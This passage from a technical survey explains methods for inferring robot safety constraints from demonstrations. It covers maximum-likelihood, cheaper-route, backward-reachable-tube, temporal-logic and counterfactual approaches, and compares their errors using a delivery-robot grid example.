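Likelihood alone doesn't favor small prohibitions. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, likelihood is highest when it forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. The subset principle gives the same answer when the hypothesis class contains every possible set. Scobee and Sastry's learner forbids less because it adds one simple prohibition at a time and stops early. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a version of the objective that subtracts a penalty for the number of prohibitions.

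The learner decides when to stop by comparing the predicted mix of routes with the recorded mix, using KL divergence. With a single recorded route, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that route's predicted probability. It falls from 2.40 to 0.34 when the learner forbids cell 1, and then to 0 when it forbids cell 6. If the learner stops when the next addition would lower the divergence by less than 0.5, it forbids only cell 1, but with a threshold of 0.1 it forbids cell 6 too.

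More recordings would help the learner avoid false prohibitions. If only cell 1 is really forbidden, about 29 of every 100 trips should cross cell 6, and a single such trip prevents the learner from forbidding cell 6. Scobee and Sastry found the same pattern in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where more demonstrations and higher thresholds led to fewer false prohibitions. With a threshold of 0.1 and 100 demonstrations, the learner identified several of the true constraints.

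They also applied the method to other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, after learning the reward from walks without the obstacle. The method found the obstacle but forbade only some of its cells, though these made the others unlikely destinations. It also forbade three free cells.

The method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If one impatient person walks across cell 1, the learner can no longer forbid that cell, however many others avoid it. The formula is exact only when each action has a predictable result.

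### Cheaper routes as presumed violations

Chou and colleagues had already used a known cost function to infer violations in 2018, without estimating how likely each route was. They assumed that the demonstrator chose the safe route with the lowest cost. Their algorithm generates lower-cost routes that the robot could physically follow between the same start and end points, and treats each one as a violation.

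Such a route usually passes through several cells, and only one of them needs to be unsafe. The learner gives each cell *i* a value *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The values along a demonstration must add up to 0, and those along a cheaper route must add up to at least 1. For the robot's grid this means

*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>3</sub> + *z*<sub>4</sub> = 0 and *z*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 1.

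Cell 1 is therefore certainly unsafe, and cells 2, 3 and 4 are certainly safe. Cells 5, 6 and 7 don't appear in either condition, so they remain undecided. Eight sets of unsafe cells fit the evidence. The smallest prohibition permits all three undecided cells, and the narrowest permitted set excludes all three.

When a more efficient route crosses several unknown cells, the learner can't tell which of them are unsafe. Chou and colleagues reduce this problem by changing only a short part of the demonstration at a time. If the new route differs from a safe one at only one point, that point must be unsafe.

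They tested the idea on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstrations, 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) sets of unsafe cells were possible.

| Demonstrations | Possible unsafe sets, using only safe routes | Possible unsafe sets, adding cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstrations could separate the last three, because no task would produce a better route through just one of the two doubtful cells. The learner also can't tell whether the interior of a thick obstacle is forbidden. A path to the interior usually has to enter the edge first, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why nobody took that path. Chou and colleagues prove that if each step covers at most a distance Δ*x*, the learner can be sure only about unsafe states within Δ*x* of the boundary.

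They call their estimate of the unsafe set conservative because, if the assumptions hold, every state in it is unsafe. A planner that avoids only those states may still enter other unsafe ones. The conservative estimate for keeping the robot safe is the set of states that are certainly safe.

### The shape of the prohibition

Dividing space into cells becomes impractical when a constraint involves many variables, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, describe the unsafe region with a few adjustable shapes, often boxes. To classify a state, the learner assumes it is unsafe and checks whether any arrangement of the shapes still fits the evidence. If none does, the state must be safe. The learner then assumes the state is safe, and if no arrangement fits, it must be unsafe. If some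 arrangement fits under each assumption, the state is undecided.

The choice of shapes can settle cases that the demonstrations leave open. Suppose an engineer assumes that the forbidden area on the robot's floor is a single rectangle. It must include cell 1 and exclude cells 2, 3 and 4, so it can't reach the top row. Cells 5, 6 and 7 are then certainly safe, even though no demonstration entered them. If the engineer allows two rectangles, the second could cover any of these three cells, so their safety is undecided again.

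Chou and colleagues show that the guarantees hold when the learner allows at least as many shapes as the true region needs. With fewer shapes, the "certainly safe" region may contain unsafe states. Demonstrations can't establish a safe upper limit on the number of shapes, because the demonstrators may never have come near one of the forbidden areas.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

Several recent methods follow a 2023 proposal by Konwoo Kim and colleagues, which treats constraint learning as a game between two players who take turns. One learns behavior that earns the highest reward under the current prohibitions. The other looks for prohibitions that this behavior violates but the expert's does not. Each new prohibition removes some of the reward that the expert had passed up.

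The resulting prohibitions may not be the ones the expert had in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain assumptions such a learner forbids every state from which failure is unavoidable. Engineers call this set of states a backward reachable tube. It includes the failures themselves, such as having hit a tree, and the earlier states in which no steering or braking could prevent the crash.

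Suppose a robot is traveling at 4 m/s toward a wall and has no room to turn. If its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second, it needs 4² / (2 × 1) = 8 meters to stop. At 5 meters from the wall, it hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. An expert driver never gets into that position, so the recordings are the same whether the expert's rule is "don't hit the wall" or "don't get into a position where you will hit the wall."

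The proof's second step compares the states that an unrestricted learner visits with those the expert visits. It assumes that both behave somewhat randomly, so the expert eventually visits every state from which it can still avoid failure. The learner then forbids exactly the states the expert never enters. When the demonstrations are this complete, permitting only the states they contain would give the same answer. The theorem doesn't show that the method gets the right answer when the demonstrations leave out parts of the safe region.

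Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars, one agile and one clumsier, that had to avoid a circular obstacle. They used about 200 demonstrations for each car. The learned prohibitions resembled the regions where the team had separately calculated that failure was unavoidable, and the region was larger for the clumsier car. They attribute the remaining errors to places the experts rarely visited.

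This matters when engineers transfer a learned prohibition to another machine. Stronger brakes that remove 2 m/s every second would stop the robot in 4 meters, so a rule learned from the weaker brakes would keep it out of positions it could handle safely. A rule learned from the stronger brakes permits 4 m/s at 5 meters from the wall, where the robot with weaker brakes can't stop in time. That robot can still use the rule if it accounts for its own brakes when planning its whole run, but it can't just check whether its current state is forbidden.

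Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines that move in different ways and forbidding only the states that all the learned prohibitions rule out. This intersection should come closer to the original rule against hitting the wall.

### Rules about order and filters for unsafe commands

Some prohibitions concern the order of events, such as moving before a traffic light turns green. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always," "eventually" and "until." Their program makes new formulas by swapping and altering parts of existing ones. A formula scores zero if any expert demonstration violates it. Otherwise, it scores higher the more of the learner's own earlier runs it rules out. The program also deducts points for longer formulas.

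The learner then looks for the most rewarding behavior that satisfies the chosen formula, and the process repeats. Cho and colleagues report that their method produced fewer violations than competing methods on four simulated tasks. They also transferred a learned rule to a real robot that had to insert a peg into a shallow, tilted hole while keeping the peg in contact with the hole.

A short formula can be a broad prohibition. "Never carry bleach" is shorter than "never carry bleach and ammonia on the same day," but it forbids much more. If no demonstrator ever carried bleach, both rules fit the recordings.

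Other researchers use learned prohibitions to train safety filters. A control barrier function gives each state a score, and a filter adjusts a controller's commands just enough to keep the score from falling below zero. Engineers need examples of safe and unsafe states to train the function. Some earlier methods treated states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, which is close to the subset principle. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) instead identifies states that a controller without safety constraints would have entered but the expert avoided.

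They compared the approaches in simulations of a simple robot, a car, a pendulum and a quadrotor. Their filters outperformed two that relied on the edge of the demonstrations or on actions the expert was unlikely to take. Their filters also performed about as well as filters trained with the true safety labels.

### Weighing doubtful steps one at a time

A learner may not need to identify the prohibitions at all. SafeQIL, a February 2026 method by Papadopoulos and Vouros, estimates how likely each state is to be among the demonstrated ones and uses that estimate to value actions directly. They contrast this method with the search for a minimal set of constraints.

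One concern is with methods that judge a whole run by multiplying the safety estimates of its steps. A run of 20 steps, each with an estimate of 0.95, gets a total of only 0.36, so the learner may reject it even though every step looks fairly safe. A large reward can also make a run attractive even if one of its steps has an estimate of 0.5.

SafeQIL uses *Q*-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. The agent receives the task's reward in familiar states, a penalty in unfamiliar ones, and a weighted mix of the two in states of intermediate familiarity. The method also discourages valuing an unfamiliar action above the action taken in the most similar demonstrated state. An agent that strays can therefore still learn to prefer actions that lead back to familiar states.

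Training pushes values toward this limit but does not guarantee that they meet it. The agent also practices in its environment while learning, so it may enter unsafe states before it learns to avoid them.

### Presumed violations inside a learned model

In October 2026, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* presented Counterfactual KKT, a method that avoids such practice. It first learns from the demonstrations how the robot's actions change its state. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions inside this learned model, so no robot has to carry them out. If a changed run would get a higher reward than the expert's, the method treats it as breaking a constraint.

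The comparison includes the estimated value of what follows the short run, since a step with a high immediate reward may lead to low rewards later. The paper proves that, with exact knowledge of the dynamics and future values, any run better than the expert's must break a constraint somewhere. Otherwise, the expert could have followed that run and then continued safely for a higher total, so the expert's behavior wouldn't have been optimal.

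The method also examines the demonstrations themselves, using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the best point within a set of limits. If the reward would keep rising in some direction from that point, a limit must be preventing movement that way. So an expert who drives close to a wall and never cuts the corner provides evidence of where the wall is.

In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden areas as a share of their combined area. The average was 0.707 for the new method and 0.425 for ICSDICE, its main competitor, which also learned from runs that might have broken the constraints. Every method had to mark the 15% of positions it considered most dangerous, so the scores measure how well each method placed its prohibitions but not whether it forbade too much overall.

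Robots that planned with the new method's maps spent 4.2% to 9.3% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14.0% to 20.9% for ICSDICE. Even robots with the true maps spent up to 6.0% of their time there, because they sometimes cut across corners.

On five harder tasks with simulated walking, hopping and running robots, the new method still produced violations, but 34.6% to 96.8% fewer than ICSDICE. For example, a four-legged robot broke the constraint on 15.3 steps out of 1,000, compared with 82.3 under ICSDICE. The new method's constraint learner used 50,000 recorded steps from experts, while ICSDICE used those and another 200,000 from less reliable behavior.

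### When nobody wanted the forbidden thing

Avoiding a route is evidence that it is forbidden only if the route would otherwise have been attractive. In Scobee and Sastry's 9 by 9 grid, one of the true constraints banned moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so hardly anyone would have made that move even without the ban. The learner therefore did not infer the constraint from the move's absence in the recordings.

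This superset error is harmless while the task stays the same. But if the robot later has to reach the top-left corner, the forbidden move becomes the obvious choice. Similarly, if a shaft lies under cell 6 of the delivery robot's floor, the robot will go straight across that cell on its first job from cell 5 to cell 7.

Unlike a child with an overly broad grammar, this learner can discover the error from a safe demonstration. If somebody goes from cell 5 to cell 7 through cells 2, 3 and 4 instead of taking the shorter route through cell 6, the learner can explain the detour by forbidding cell 6. The operators have to record that trip before the robot attempts it, so demonstrations with many different purposes are more useful than repeated recordings of one job.

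### When the demonstrator was merely suboptimal

A demonstrator might also have avoided cell 1 out of habit, or to greet a colleague near cell 3. Under the probability model above, a person with no restrictions avoids cell 1 on 12.7% of trips, and the chance of avoiding it on three independent trips is about 0.2%. For people who care half as much about each extra move, the chances are 28% for one trip and 2% for three. The conclusion depends on how well the learner has modeled human carelessness, and shared habits can make all the trips misleading in the same way.

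Chou and colleagues allow for suboptimal demonstrators, whose cost may exceed the best possible cost by up to a fraction *δ*. The learner then treats a route as a violation only if it costs less than the demonstrated cost divided by 1 + *δ*. The shortcut through cell 1 takes half as many moves as the recorded trip, so it still counts as a violation for any *δ* below 1. Routes that save too little to meet the threshold no longer count, so the learner forbids less.

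In one experiment, people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. Chou and colleagues assumed that any route that cost less than 90% as much as the person's was unsafe, and that the probability of a violation fell steadily from 1 at 90% to 0 at 100%. The learned map had a larger error than the maps from their other experiments. Their 2019 method can instead ignore some presumed violations and find the prohibition that explains as many as possible. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to continuous movement and accepts demonstrations that may be suboptimal.

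One experiment in the October 2026 paper produced too strict a rule. A simulated four-legged robot had to stay at or above position −3. From one demonstration, the version of the method that is given the form of the constraint estimated the limit at −2.05, which wrongly ruled out the positions between −3 and −2.05. The researchers link the error to a demonstration that fitted the conditions for optimality less well than the others. ICSDICE estimated the limit at −3.99, which wrongly permits almost one unit beyond the true boundary.

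A mistaken reward has the same effect as a careless demonstrator. If the person avoided cell 1 to save the battery because the cell is carpeted, their route was the best one, and it looks like a detour only because the learner's reward counts moves. Yang and Sibai note a similar problem with their filters. If the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons unrelated to safety, the learner may forbid the states the expert skipped.

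### Evidence and errors compared

| Approach | Needs besides safe demonstrations | Main errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoRL | features that capture the constraints | forbids safe behavior that the demonstrations don't cover |
| Scobee and Sastry | the reward, a model of the environment and a stopping threshold | permits forbidden things nobody wanted; forbids safe things people happened to avoid |
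| Chou and colleagues | the cost, a limit on suboptimality and a way to simulate routes | leaves many states undecided; forbids safe ones if demonstrators were worse than assumed |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros | the reward and an environment for practice | accepts some unsafe steps when the expected reward is high |
| Counterfactual KKT | the reward and near-optimal demonstrations that also reveal the dynamics | misplaces prohibitions where the reward or learned dynamics are wrong |

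CoCoRL's basic guarantee assumes nothing about the demonstrator's purpose, so a wrong assumption about that purpose can't make it certify anything unsafe. The other methods can explain why a particular shortcut is missing from the recordings, but only by assuming what the demonstrator wanted and how well they pursued it.

An engineer can use this evidence without permitting everything it doesn't rule out. On the delivery robot's floor, the detour is a good reason to forbid cell 1, but the robot can still avoid cells 5, 6 and 7 until somebody demonstrates a trip through them or confirms that they are safe.
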